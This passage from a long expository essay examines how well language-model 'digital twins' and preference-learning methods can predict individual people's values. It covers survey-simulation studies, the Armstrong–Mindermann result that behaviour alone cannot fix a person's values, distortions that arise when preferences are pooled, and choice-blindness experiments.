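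The hardest subject to predict was Inglehart's question, which asks people to choose between order, a say in decisions, stable prices and free speech. Even with 200 other statements from a respondent, the models of 2024 got only 30% to 38% of the answers right, compared with 25% for random choice. Yet Inglehart had forecast decades in advance how whole countries' answers would change.

A high score can also come from agreement within a population. Untrained Llama did best on people from Oceania, who were all New Zealanders in this data. Their answers were more alike than those of people from other continents, so guessing the usual answer was right more often.

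Each person took the survey only once, so the results can't show how much of the missing 25% is inconsistency that nobody could predict.

### Dividing by a person's own consistency

Park, Zou and colleagues dealt with this in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) by questioning people twice. They recruited 1,052 American adults. An automated voice interviewer spent about two hours asking each of them for their life story and their views on society, making up follow-up questions as it went. The participants then answered the core of the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

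For each participant, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript and told it to answer as that person would. They judged the result by normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy / person's own consistency

Suppose Nora answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of her answers two weeks later. If the model predicts 68 of the 100 correctly, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85. Her neighbour answers the same questions but repeats only 60 of his answers, and the model predicts 54 of the 100 correctly. Its normalised accuracy for him is 54/60, or 0.90, which is higher than for Nora even though it made 46 mistakes about him and 32 about her.

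The first version of the study, which used GPT-4o, became known for a normalised accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that simulations based only on demographic facts reached about 70%. The 85% figure is easy to misread as the share of answers that were correct, or as a measure of how fully the model knew a person.

In a revision of November 2026, Park and colleagues made plain accuracy the main result. They also dropped 27 questions that the interviewer had already asked in nearly the same words, and replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5. The second column below shows their figures divided by 79.5%, the participants' average consistency. The third shows how much of the gap between the accuracy of always predicting the sample's most common answer and that 79.5% each method closes.

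| Prediction | Accuracy (%) | Divided by consistency (%) | Distance covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35 | 44 | – |
| Most common answer | 59.3 | 75 | 0 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4 | 76 | 5 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 87 | 50 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 92 | 67 |
| Trained model, interview and survey answers | 75.2 | 95 | 79 |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 | 100 |

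Treating all 1,052 people as identical scores 75% on the normalised scale, so the third column better shows how much the models captured of the differences between people. By that measure, models given demographic facts captured almost none of the differences, while models given an interview and survey answers captured two-thirds. The latter result is a large improvement on the models that could not beat the most common answer in 2024, though the two tests used different questions and people.

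As with film ratings, a model can predict a person's answers more accurately than she repeats them. Someone who gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten will give the same answer on two occasions 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a predictor who knew her usual answer would be right 90% of the time. The gap between the models' accuracy and the best achievable accuracy may therefore be larger than the table suggests.

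### Where the improvement came from

Claude Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate than GPT-4o on the survey. The gain was only 0.2 points larger when the model had a full interview with survey answers than when it had a line of demographic facts, and that difference could easily be chance. If newer models had become better at using what a person tells them, the difference should have been larger. On a smaller set of 50 people, OpenAI's models improved by five points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol with the same prompt, and GPT-6.1 Sol only matched Opus.

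When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A bullet-point summary did almost as well as the full transcript, so the model relied much more on what people said than on how they said it.

In their interviews, participants directly stated the answer to about one question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, but that is a fact about the person rather than a value. The survey covers both, and the facts are easier to predict. GPT-4o was right 96% of the time about whether people had ever worked for as long as a year, but only 39% of the time about their views on spanking children.

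Accuracy also depends on how close a new question is to one the person has already answered. A model predicting someone's view of sex before marriage could use her answer about sex between teenagers. In an exploratory test with 100 participants, GPT-4o's accuracy was 64% when the researchers removed only the target question from the survey answers it received. It fell to 60% when they removed the whole block of related questions, barely better than predicting the most common answer. This drop is a weakness because a method that specifies a person's values should predict their judgements in new cases.

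The simulations failed to predict how people would act on their values. In economic games where participants decided how much money to share, or whether to cooperate with a stranger, the simulations were no more accurate than assuming that everybody would make the average choice, and the interviews did not help. Participants' own choices two weeks later matched their first ones clearly better than the simulations did, so there was something stable to predict. People's descriptions of their own generosity may not show how much money they would give away.

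Three of the researchers founded a company that sells simulations of people, but only after designing the study and collecting the data. The study's sample probably makes people look somewhat more predictable than they are. The models were about four points less accurate for 415 participants who completed the interview but did not return for the second round.

### Digital twins

Market researchers call such a simulation a "digital twin", and hope to question the twin instead of the customer. In 2025 Toubia and colleagues released Twin-2K-500, a dataset for building twins from 2,058 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. Modellers can use 500 of each person's answers as input and test their predictions on 88 other answers. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the first twins were 71.7% accurate, which is 87.7% of people's own consistency when asked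 again, and reproduced about half of the behavioural effects tested.

This kind of accuracy mixes the ability to predict a group's average with the ability to rank its members. Suppose four people rate the importance of privacy as 3, 5, 5 and 7. A program that predicts 5 for everyone gets the average and half of the individual answers right, but its predictions don't show who cares most about privacy. Another program that predicts 1, 3, 3 and 5 gets every answer wrong and the average wrong by two points, but puts the four people in the right order.

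*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a harder test, in which researchers invited the same Americans back for new studies and compared each person's answers with her digital twin's. In an early version of the paper, the average correlation between the two was only about 0.2. Detailed personal data helped the twins rank people but did little to improve predictions of exact answers or group averages. The twins were also too similar to one another, leaned towards stereotypes and behaved more rationally than people do.

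The games in Park's study show that a model's predictions can correlate with people's choices even when the model ranks people poorly. In a subsample of 100 people, GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.42 with each person's pattern of choices across the five games. A model can achieve that by predicting that everyone will give more in one game than in another, as most people do. Within a single game, the correlation across people averaged 0.09, so the predictions gave almost no information about who was more generous than whom.

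Attitudes were much easier to rank than generosity. For survey questions with ordered answers, Opus's predictions from interviews and survey answers correlated at 0.64 with people's actual answers. People's own answers two weeks apart correlated at 0.76.

For personality, the results depend on how much information the model has about the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions from text that people had written, and found that the models often stayed close to what they would predict for anybody. A small average error is weak evidence that a model can tell people apart, because if most people score between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, guessing 3.5 for everyone will usually be off by less than half a point. Using an interview and survey answers, Park and colleagues reduced the error to 0.47 points, compared with 0.65 for guessing the average. People's own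 second answers differed from their first by 0.30 points.

Organising the data better may also help. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used Twin-2K-500 to learn which earlier answers matter for which new question. Giving a small model only those answers, instead of the full list, raised its rate of exactly correct answers from 57% to 62%. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) sorts a person's answers into background, way of making decisions and priorities. Both papers suggest that a model may overlook useful evidence in a long transcript, so current scores may understate how much people's answers reveal.

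### A person's values in a paragraph

A transcript of 500 answers may predict well, but nobody could read it and say what the person cares about. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to compress such evidence into a short description in ordinary language. One language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile that might explain them. A second model predicts the person's other ratings from the profile alone.

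The researchers measured how much the profile retains by calculating how surprising a person's new answers were given the model's predictions, in bits, the same measure used for the chords in Brahms. Suppose her answers carry 1.00 bit of surprise on average when the model has no information about her. The average falls to 0.80 bits when the model has all her earlier ratings, and to 0.85 when it has the profile instead. The ratings remove 0.20 bits and the profile removes 0.15, so the profile keeps 75% of the useful information in the ratings.

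The best profiles kept over 70% on four large datasets covering political opinions, hate speech, offensive chatbot replies and moral judgements. Demographic facts were much less useful, except for political opinions, where party affiliation was very informative.

The 70% is a share of what the model could learn from the person's ratings, not of her values, and what it could learn may be small. But a profile has an advantage over the lists of numbers from the Netflix contest, because the person can read it and object. If Nora's profile said that she likes old-fashioned music, she could answer that she can't stand Haydn. The profile also gives a possible reason for her ratings, but nobody in this procedure asks her whether it is her reason.

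Sorensen and colleagues then sorted people into a few groups and gave each group one profile. For the political opinions and the chatbot replies, two groups kept more than half of the usable information, and eight groups worked about as well as individual profiles. Much of what looked like individual prediction therefore came from recognizing a person's type. Eight types may be enough to predict opinions on gun control, but they leave out nearly everything idiosyncratic. The groups kept much less of the information about hate speech and moral judgements, perhaps because people differ in more ways on those subjects, or because the method missed the right groups.

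### The value or the wording

A model that predicts a person's choices may still have learned the wrong reason for them. Ashkinaze and colleagues built the Deep Value Benchmark (2025) to test this. They gave language models a series of choices in which a value always came with a superficial feature. For example, a user might always prefer an option that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. They then swapped the features, so the model had to choose for the user between avoiding harm in informal language and promoting justice in formal language.

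A model that had learned the value would choose to avoid harm. Nine models did so only 30% of the time on average, and each did so less than half the time. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The user's choices fit both explanations equally well, so following the wording was not a logical error. But most people would expect a person's concern about harm to matter more than her taste in prose, and the models' answers seem to reflect the opposite assumption.

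The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The result still casts doubt on accuracy scores from ordinary tests, where values and surface features usually occur together. If Nora's favourite recordings all happen to be slow, a model could predict her choices for months, and its accuracy wouldn't show whether it had learned that she likes Brahms or that she likes slow music.

### People who change their minds

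Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* that the same person may be cautious in one situation and take risks in another. Training a model on one preference can make it worse at serving the opposite one. After training on only one of the two opposing preferences in each scenario, Llama-3.1-8B picked the right option 94% of the time for that preference but 64% for the other. When the researchers trained it on both preferences in every scenario at once, the figures were 92% and 86%. The model could then infer which preference to follow from three of the user's earlier choices.

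This makes a model more flexible, but it doesn't predict how anyone will change. The scenarios were generated, not taken from real people's lives. Wang and colleagues say their method does not yet track preferences over a long period. It also covers only a few simple oppositions, such as taking or avoiding risks.

*UserToolBench* (2026) includes a preliminary test with ten invented users whose preferences change over time. The models had to follow each user's latest preference when carrying out requests. GPT-5.4 got the whole sequence of actions right 30% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro 38% and GLM-5 49%.

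A model is right to follow the latest preference when a user has given up meat, but doing so could be a mistake with attitudes, which mostly returned to a settled baseline in the American panels. A good model of a changing person would have to distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one.

*HorizonBench* (2026) covers a wider range of changing preferences, with 52 items on subjects from food to risk. It describes preferences by general attributes, such as spiciness or crowd size, so that every item applies to everyone. This makes people easy to compare but makes it hard to record a preference as specific as a love of one composer.

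### From simulated people to simulated populations

A model can predict individuals fairly well and still give a wrong picture of the population when its predictions are added up. Suppose 60% of a town supports a new tram line and nothing distinguishes the supporters from the opponents. The most accurate guess for every resident is "support", which is right for 60% of them but implies that the whole town is in favour.

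Park and colleagues found milder versions of this in their simulated sample. With demographic facts alone, the spread of the simulated answers was only 70% of the real spread. Adding interviews and survey answers raised it to 87%. The simulated people's attitudes also followed more closely from being liberal or conservative than real people's do. When the researchers ran five psychological experiments on the simulated people, the effects were typically about five times too large, even with the richest information.

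The model's predictions of the average answers were also wrong. When it was given people's interviews and survey answers, the simulated average for a question was off by 0.16 standard deviations, about the error expected from asking 25 real people chosen at random. When it was given only demographic facts, the error was 0.31, about the error expected from asking seven. The simulation included 1,052 people, but averaging could not remove errors that the model made in the same direction about most of them.

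In this study, predictions about individuals and populations improved together, and the trained model that was most accurate about individuals also produced the least distorted population. These results are evidence against the idea that populations are always easier to predict than individuals.

Models do better when the task is to predict a group directly. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures the error as the share of predicted answers that would have to change to match the real survey. If the true shares are 50, 30 and 20% and a model predicts 55, 28 and 17%, the error is 5%. Given a few examples, Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 6.1% on opinion surveys and 3.3% on a set of new questions. It also got the direction of differences between groups right 81% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographic facts and 50% for always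 predicting no difference.

Pew Research Center reports that studies have found that AI-generated estimates stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats, and understate how much people disagree.

The gap between individual and group prediction in late 2026 therefore depends largely on the question. A model predicts a person best when she has already answered something similar, and the same seems to hold for the public. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, a question that pollsters ask constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, it was wrong by as much as 12.8 points, whereas a poll of real people is no less precise when the question is new. The three work with a survey firm that would lose business to digital twins, but the pattern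 is plausible because a model's training text contains many old polls on presidential approval.

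## A proof that behaviour alone does not fix a person's values

A digital twin could predict everything a person does and still leave open what they value. Tom buys tickets for twelve concerts a year and never goes. After a few seasons, anyone could predict what he will do next year. But he might love music and be too tired to go out on the night, or he might find concerts dull but want to keep the orchestra in business.

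Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour never settles such questions by itself. They treat it as the joint product of two things:

behaviour = planner(wants)

The wants are a function that scores every action in every situation. The planner is the procedure that turns those scores into actions, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. We observe only the behaviour, and many pairs of planner and wants produce the same behaviour, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and (−3) × (−4). The proof is that any wants fit the behaviour, because we can pair them with a planner that ignores the scores and produces whatever Tom did.

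### Four readings of Tom

| Reading | What Tom wants | How he decides | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect pursuer | To buy tickets and stay at home | Always picks what he wants most | More tickets, quiet evenings |
| Perfect failure | To buy no tickets and go out on concert nights | Always picks what he wants least | Someone to reverse all his choices |
| No wants | Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Nothing |
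| Ordinary | To hear the concerts | Underestimates the effort of going out | A friend who calls for him at seven |

The first three readings are Armstrong and Mindermann's extreme cases. In the first, Tom is a perfect pursuer, so whatever he does scores 1, everything else scores 0, and he picks the highest score. In the second, he is a perfect failure, so whatever he does scores −1, everything else scores 0, and he picks the lowest score. In the third, every score is 0.

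Most people would choose the fourth. Suppose a concert is worth 10 points to Tom, getting there takes 6 points of effort, and a ticket costs the equivalent of 2. When he buys the ticket in September, he expects to gain 2 points. By the night of the concert, he has already paid, but immediate effort feels twice as large to him, so he weighs 10 points against 12 and stays at home.

Watching Tom for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what he would do in every possible situation, including when somebody drives him to the hall. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where choosing between two theories that always give the same predictions makes no practical difference. The choice matters for Tom because he would need different help under each reading, and no plan is safe under all of them.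 If the worst possible plan could leave him 100 points short of the best outcome, every plan risks leaving him at least 50 points short.

### Why the simplest account may be the wrong one

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reading by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue in two steps that preferring the simplest reading does not single out the ordinary one.

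Every reading of Tom contains a recipe for his behaviour, since running its planner on its wants produces that behaviour. So we can take the simplest reading, use it to generate the behaviour, and add the short instruction "do this, whatever he wants". The result is the reading with no wants, and it is only slightly longer than the simplest one. If the simplest takes a million bits and the instruction takes 100, the reading with no wants takes at most 1,000,100 bits. The readings in which Tom perfectly pursues his wants, or perfectly fails to, are just as short.

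The second step is a conjecture that the ordinary reading is much longer, say 1,050,000 bits. Under the usual rule, each extra bit halves a theory's probability, so the ordinary reading would have almost no probability. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the ordinary reading must include the exact size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and after centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple method for separating wants from mistakes.

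The best objection is to this second step. If Tom's brain works by wanting things and pursuing them imperfectly, the ordinary reading could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate his behaviour. It would then take the million bits, and the reading with no wants would take slightly more. An argument like the second step would also count against physics, where a single law that lists every event fits the data perfectly, yet few physicists would conclude that simplicity is a poor guide to the laws of nature. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, called the corresponding assumption in an earlier draft strong and unjustified, but found the reply convincing.

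Even if the critic is right, simplicity can't rule out that Tom wants the opposite of what he seems to want. We can reverse both halves of the ordinary reading, so that Tom hates concerts and his planner treats everything he hates as something he likes. The reversal adds very little to the program, and a second reversal restores the original, so neither version is clearly simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time, or requiring the planner and the wants to be about equally complex, and concluded that neither would solve the problem.

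### Adding assumptions

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these assumptions normative and compare their result to Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

Research on human error could supply some of these assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Because people commonly underestimate how long a task will take, we can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. But if we wrongly blamed a weakness for immediate pleasures, we might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

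A known error can even reveal preferences that perfect rationality would hide. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), the routes to two rewards pass a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward she prefers, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for her favourite. Similarly, if Tom foresaw that he would stay at home, he would buy no tickets, and we would never learn that he prefers Brahms to boxing.

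We could also ask Tom what he values. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, talking is behaviour too, so "I love music" is evidence only if we assume that Tom usually means what he says. That assumption seems reasonable, and there is some evidence that people's stated reasons match their answers. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), participants ranked the values behind each answer they gave, and a language model judged that 95.3% of the answers fitted the stated values. Swapping each person's top two values lowered this to 84.5%, so the order carried some information. But people who give an answer and a reason together may choose the reason to suit the answer, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that changing the order of questions can alter what people say they value.

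We might also look inside the decision procedure. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. Either she wants his money and is judging by the cards, or she wants him to win and is judging by how confident he looks. She would call in both cases, but if her decision procedure were a program that calculated her odds from the cards, that would suggest she wants the money. With a real person, we would first need to know which brain activity represents the cards.

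### How other people's behaviour can help

One could also assume that people decide in the same way but want different things. Shah and colleagues tested a narrower version, in which one simulated agent uses the same planner for similar tasks. That assumption alone doesn't rule out that the agent wants the opposite of what its behaviour suggests, because an agent that always does what it likes least could do so in every task. The researchers therefore also assumed either that the agent was fairly competent or that they already knew what it wanted in some tasks. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network used to learn it planned so inaccurately that the errors outweighed the benefit.

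If many people share a planner, data about a population can help specify what one person wants. Let *v* be the value of a concert to Tom, and *k* the factor by which he magnifies immediate effort. He bought a ticket, so *v* is at least 6 + 2 = 8. He stayed at home, so *v* is less than 6*k*. If we don't know *k*, he might value the concert at 8 or at 80.

Suppose researchers know from other evidence what concerts are worth to a few hundred other ticket holders. If those who value a concert above 12 go and the rest stay at home, *k* is 2. If Tom plans as they do, his *v* is between 8 and 12. Nora buys tickets and goes, so her *v* is at least 12. Researchers can therefore use the population data to work out how people plan, then infer what each person wants from that person's own behaviour.

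The estimate is reliable only if the assumption is correct. If Tom finds immediate effort unusually off-putting and his *k* is 4, his *v* could be as high as 24. Shah and colleagues think even one person probably has different biases in different kinds of task.

The theorem does not support the claim that a person's values are harder to specify than a population's, because survey answers are also behaviour. If more people say that divorce is justifiable, more people may have come to accept it, or those who already accepted it may have become more willing to say so. The theorem also applies to values that nearly everyone shares.

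### Inferring one value from another

Even if we could reliably interpret Tom's behaviour, we would see him make only a tiny fraction of the choices he could face. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem and argues that it is easier to solve than it looks. People value many things because they lead to other things, so we can infer unseen values from known ones. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health.

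In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome *o* is

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*)

where r(*o*) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake. Impact is the difference that *o* makes to the expected value of another outcome *x*, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam counts having flu as −100 and staying well as 0. She thinks a vaccine would lower her risk from 10% to 4%, so her expected loss falls from 10 to 4 and the impact is +6. If the injection is unpleasant in itself, with an r of −1, she values being vaccinated at 5. If she thought she was immune, the impact would be zero.

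This structure includes the reasons that Sotala found missing from a bare ranking, so we can apply it to situations nobody has met before. If Nora loves hearing Brahms in concert, we can infer that she would object to a plan to turn the concert hall into flats, even if she has never thought about it. We can also infer what someone values from what they do, though less reliably. Miriam's vaccination suggests that she wants to avoid flu, but she may have been vaccinated only because her employer insisted.

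But the formula doesn't explain why r is high for Brahms and low for Debussy. De Font-Reaulx quotes a passage in which Hume asks a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. Nora may be just as quickly unable to give further reasons. The scorpion example works for a stranger because nearly everybody values health, so it doesn't test whether the method can find an idiosyncratic value.

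De Font-Reaulx accepts that Spotify can use statistics about other listeners to predict which unfamiliar bands a listener will like, but objects that such methods need precedents. But for brute likings, similarity to known likings may be the only evidence available. Nora's love of Brahms might make it more likely that she would enjoy Dvořák, even though hearing Dvořák is not a means to hearing Brahms.

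De Font-Reaulx also claims that human values are not irreducibly complex. Whether that is true depends on how many of their values people hold for their own sake. If a woman's thousand values all serve ten basic ones, we need only those ten and her beliefs to specify them all. The formula saves little work if she holds 900 of them for their own sake, such as her likings for particular songs, places and people.

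### When pooling people misstates the group

Borrowing information from other people becomes risky when their wants conflict. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when a program learns one set of scores from many people's choices. Developers train chatbots in this way, usually with the formula

chance of choosing *a* over *b* = e^u(*a*) / (e^u(*a*) + e^u(*b*))

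where *u* is an option's score. The formula assumes that everybody has the same scores and that disagreement is noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data "hidden context". One example is which person made each choice.

They proved that, with enough data and every pair compared equally often, the fitted scores rank options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each option wins. Their own numerical example works for a concert hall with 100 subscribers:

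| Subscribers | Brahms | Film music | Quiz night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 65% | 25% |

Brahms has by far the highest average value and beats each alternative by 60 to 40. But film music beats the quiz by 90 to 10, which gives it a higher average share than Brahms, so the program ranks film music first. The ranking also depends on the other options, since Brahms would rank first without the quiz.

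A better formula can't always solve the problem. Suppose half the subscribers value a new series at +3 and half at −1, compared with 0 for the old one. Half would choose the new series and half the old, and the average value of the new series would be +1. If the values were +1 and −3 instead, the subscribers would make the same choices, but the average would be −1. Nobody could tell from those choices whether the new series would make the group better or worse off on average.

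*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) reports a similar distortion in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car. When the responses were pooled, "not too likely" ranked first, though it was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. Averaging the groups' estimated preferences put "not at all likely" first instead. These estimates depend on a model that infers strength of preference from an answer's popularity, but the distortion fits the theory.

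### Telling a mixture apart

Programs could instead look for several groups with different tastes, but short answers may not contain enough information. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give an example with four items, which could be composers in two towns:

| Town | Half the residents | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First | Brahms, Dvořák, Debussy, Ravel | Dvořák, Brahms, Ravel, Debussy |
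| Second | Brahms, Dvořák, Ravel, Debussy | Dvořák, Brahms, Debussy, Ravel |

If each resident ranks only two or three of the composers, the results from the two towns will be identical. But in the first town, people who prefer Brahms to Dvořák also prefer Debussy to Ravel, while in the second they prefer Ravel to Debussy. A researcher who picked the wrong mixture would be wrong every time they predicted a person's preference in one pair from their preference in the other. Rankings of all four composers would distinguish the towns, and so would asking the same person about both pairs. In the standard model of noisy rankings, telling *k* groups apart requires each person to rank at least 2*k* items.

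The requirement is lower if tastes vary smoothly instead of falling into separate groups. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) assumes that tastes follow a normal distribution, and proves that the correlations between them can be recovered from choices of the best of three options, but not from choices between two.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, asked what an even split can reveal when nobody knows who gave which answer. It might come from people who waver, from two settled camps, or from indifferent people who had to pick something. Asking the same people again separates the camps from the rest:

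| Source of the split | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with herself |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% |
| Two settled camps | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% |

Saravanan and colleagues proved that lasting disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, is twice the gap between how often different people disagree and how often the same person disagrees with herself. If those figures are 50% and 30%, lasting disagreement is 2 × 0.2, or 0.4. The proof assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on her memory of the first. To separate wavering from indifference, researchers must also let people answer that they have no preference. Hönekopp's judges rated every face twice for much the same reason.

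But repeating the question would not help with Tom. He stays at home every time, so this method would record a lasting preference for staying at home.

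## Swapped photographs and the student of music: whether a taste exists before it is asked for

Tom may love music or may only want to keep the orchestra in business, and we can't tell which from his behaviour alone. Either way, he wants something before anyone asks him about it. But some preferences may not exist until someone asks about them, because people can form them while answering. People can also set out to acquire a value they know they don't yet have.

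### The swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed them a photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of the six, he used a card trick to hand over the face they had rejected.

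People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at once, or 13%. Counting people who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong raises the figure to at most 26%. Each participant had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. People noticed more swaps with unlimited time, but the similarity of the two faces made no clear difference. People who catch one swap start to watch for others, and excluding all trials after a person's first catch lowers the 26% to about 20%, according to Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*.

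Most people who missed a swap explained a choice they hadn't made. Judges who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some reasons could apply only to the wrong photograph, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had picked a blonde woman. Others could apply only to the original, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn, so some of the real reason had survived the swap. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

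Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, tried the trick on 180 shoppers in a Swedish supermarket. Each shopper tasted two jams and smelled two teas, named a favourite of each, then tried the favourites again and explained the choice. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, so an experimenter could turn one over unnoticed. Each shopper had either the jam or the tea swapped.

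The shoppers detected about a third of the swaps. This count is generous, because in more than a third of those detections the shopper only remarked that the sample seemed different the second time, for example stronger or sweeter. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, no more than half the shoppers noticed. The half of the shoppers who expected to take home whatever they chose had more reason to be careful, but they caught about as many jam swaps as the others and fewer tea swaps (20% against 46%).

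### What people chose the second time

Psychologists had reported since the 1950s that people like a thing more once they have chosen it, but in 2010 Chen and Risen pointed out a flaw in the usual evidence. Suppose a woman's settled liking is 6 for a landscape and 5 for a still life, but on the first day she happens to rate both at 5.5. She will probably choose the landscape, and her next ratings will probably be closer to 6 and 5. The ratings have moved apart although her taste has stayed the same. Chen and Risen found this spread even when people made the choice after both ratings, so the choice could not have caused it.

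Swapping the photographs avoids the flaw, because people see either their own choice or the opposite one at random. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 people and then showed them all the pairs again. People chose the same face 93% of the time when there had been no swap, 57% after a swap, and 44% after a swap they had missed.

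The 57% is the fairer figure to compare with 93%, since people who miss a swap may have cared less about that pair to begin with. The 44% comes from only 80 choices, so it is not clearly different from 50%. On average, the trick may have removed the original preference without creating the opposite one.

People had also spent longer looking at the rejected face, and familiarity can make a face more attractive. In a second experiment, Johansson and colleagues openly handed 20 people some of the faces they had rejected to look at for ten seconds. These people stuck to their original choice for 78% of those pairs, while another group of 20 did so for 62% of swapped pairs. The difference is only just statistically significant, but it suggests that believing you chose a face affects your later preference more than looking at it does.

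Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the test on a computer with 32 people in Singapore, who noticed 17% of the swaps immediately. The researchers were worried about the Lund ratings because people there had always rated the supposedly chosen face first. Rating order could have affected the results of the first Lund experiment, but not the second, which had no ratings. In Singapore, people rated all the faces separately about six minutes after choosing, and 25 of them did so again about two weeks later. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher those 25 people rated the face they had really chosen.

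| After choosing, people | Minutes later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing more | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Explaining a real choice strengthened the preference almost as much as explaining a false one weakened it. Asking people for their reasons can therefore change their answers even without deception, and may have produced part of the 93% consistency in Lund. But two weeks later the three figures were nearly the same. The original preferences had survived, much as attitudes in the American panels returned to a baseline.

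The effects of other false feedback may last longer. Strandberg and colleagues reported lasting changes in political attitudes in a 2018 paper listed in the Choice Blindness Lab's *Publications*.

### Made in the asking, or poorly watched

Johansson and colleagues think that people partly infer what they like from what they believe they chose, as an onlooker would. If that is right, a researcher who asks about a taste may help to create it. People may also have preferences all along but not monitor weak ones closely, especially when nothing important depends on the result.

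Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, illustrate the problem with Helena, who chooses a blue dress for a party because it is brighter. The shop assistant packs a grey one by mistake. At home, Helena tells her flatmate she chose the grey dress because it is more elegant. She may be wrong about both what she chose and what she prefers, or she may now prefer the grey dress and be unaware only that her choice has changed. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett think the second description deserves more attention than it has had, and the later choices in Lund support it.

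The evidence on who catches swaps supports the idea of weak, poorly monitored preferences. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, reports that people catch more swaps when their original preference is strong, they are confident in it, and they know the options well. Hall's shoppers were more likely to notice a swap if they had liked one jam much more than the other, though this didn't hold for tea. In Vogel's online experiment with 200 people, those who had no warning missed 58% of the swaps, and those who knew to expect swaps and were trying to spot them still missed 24%.

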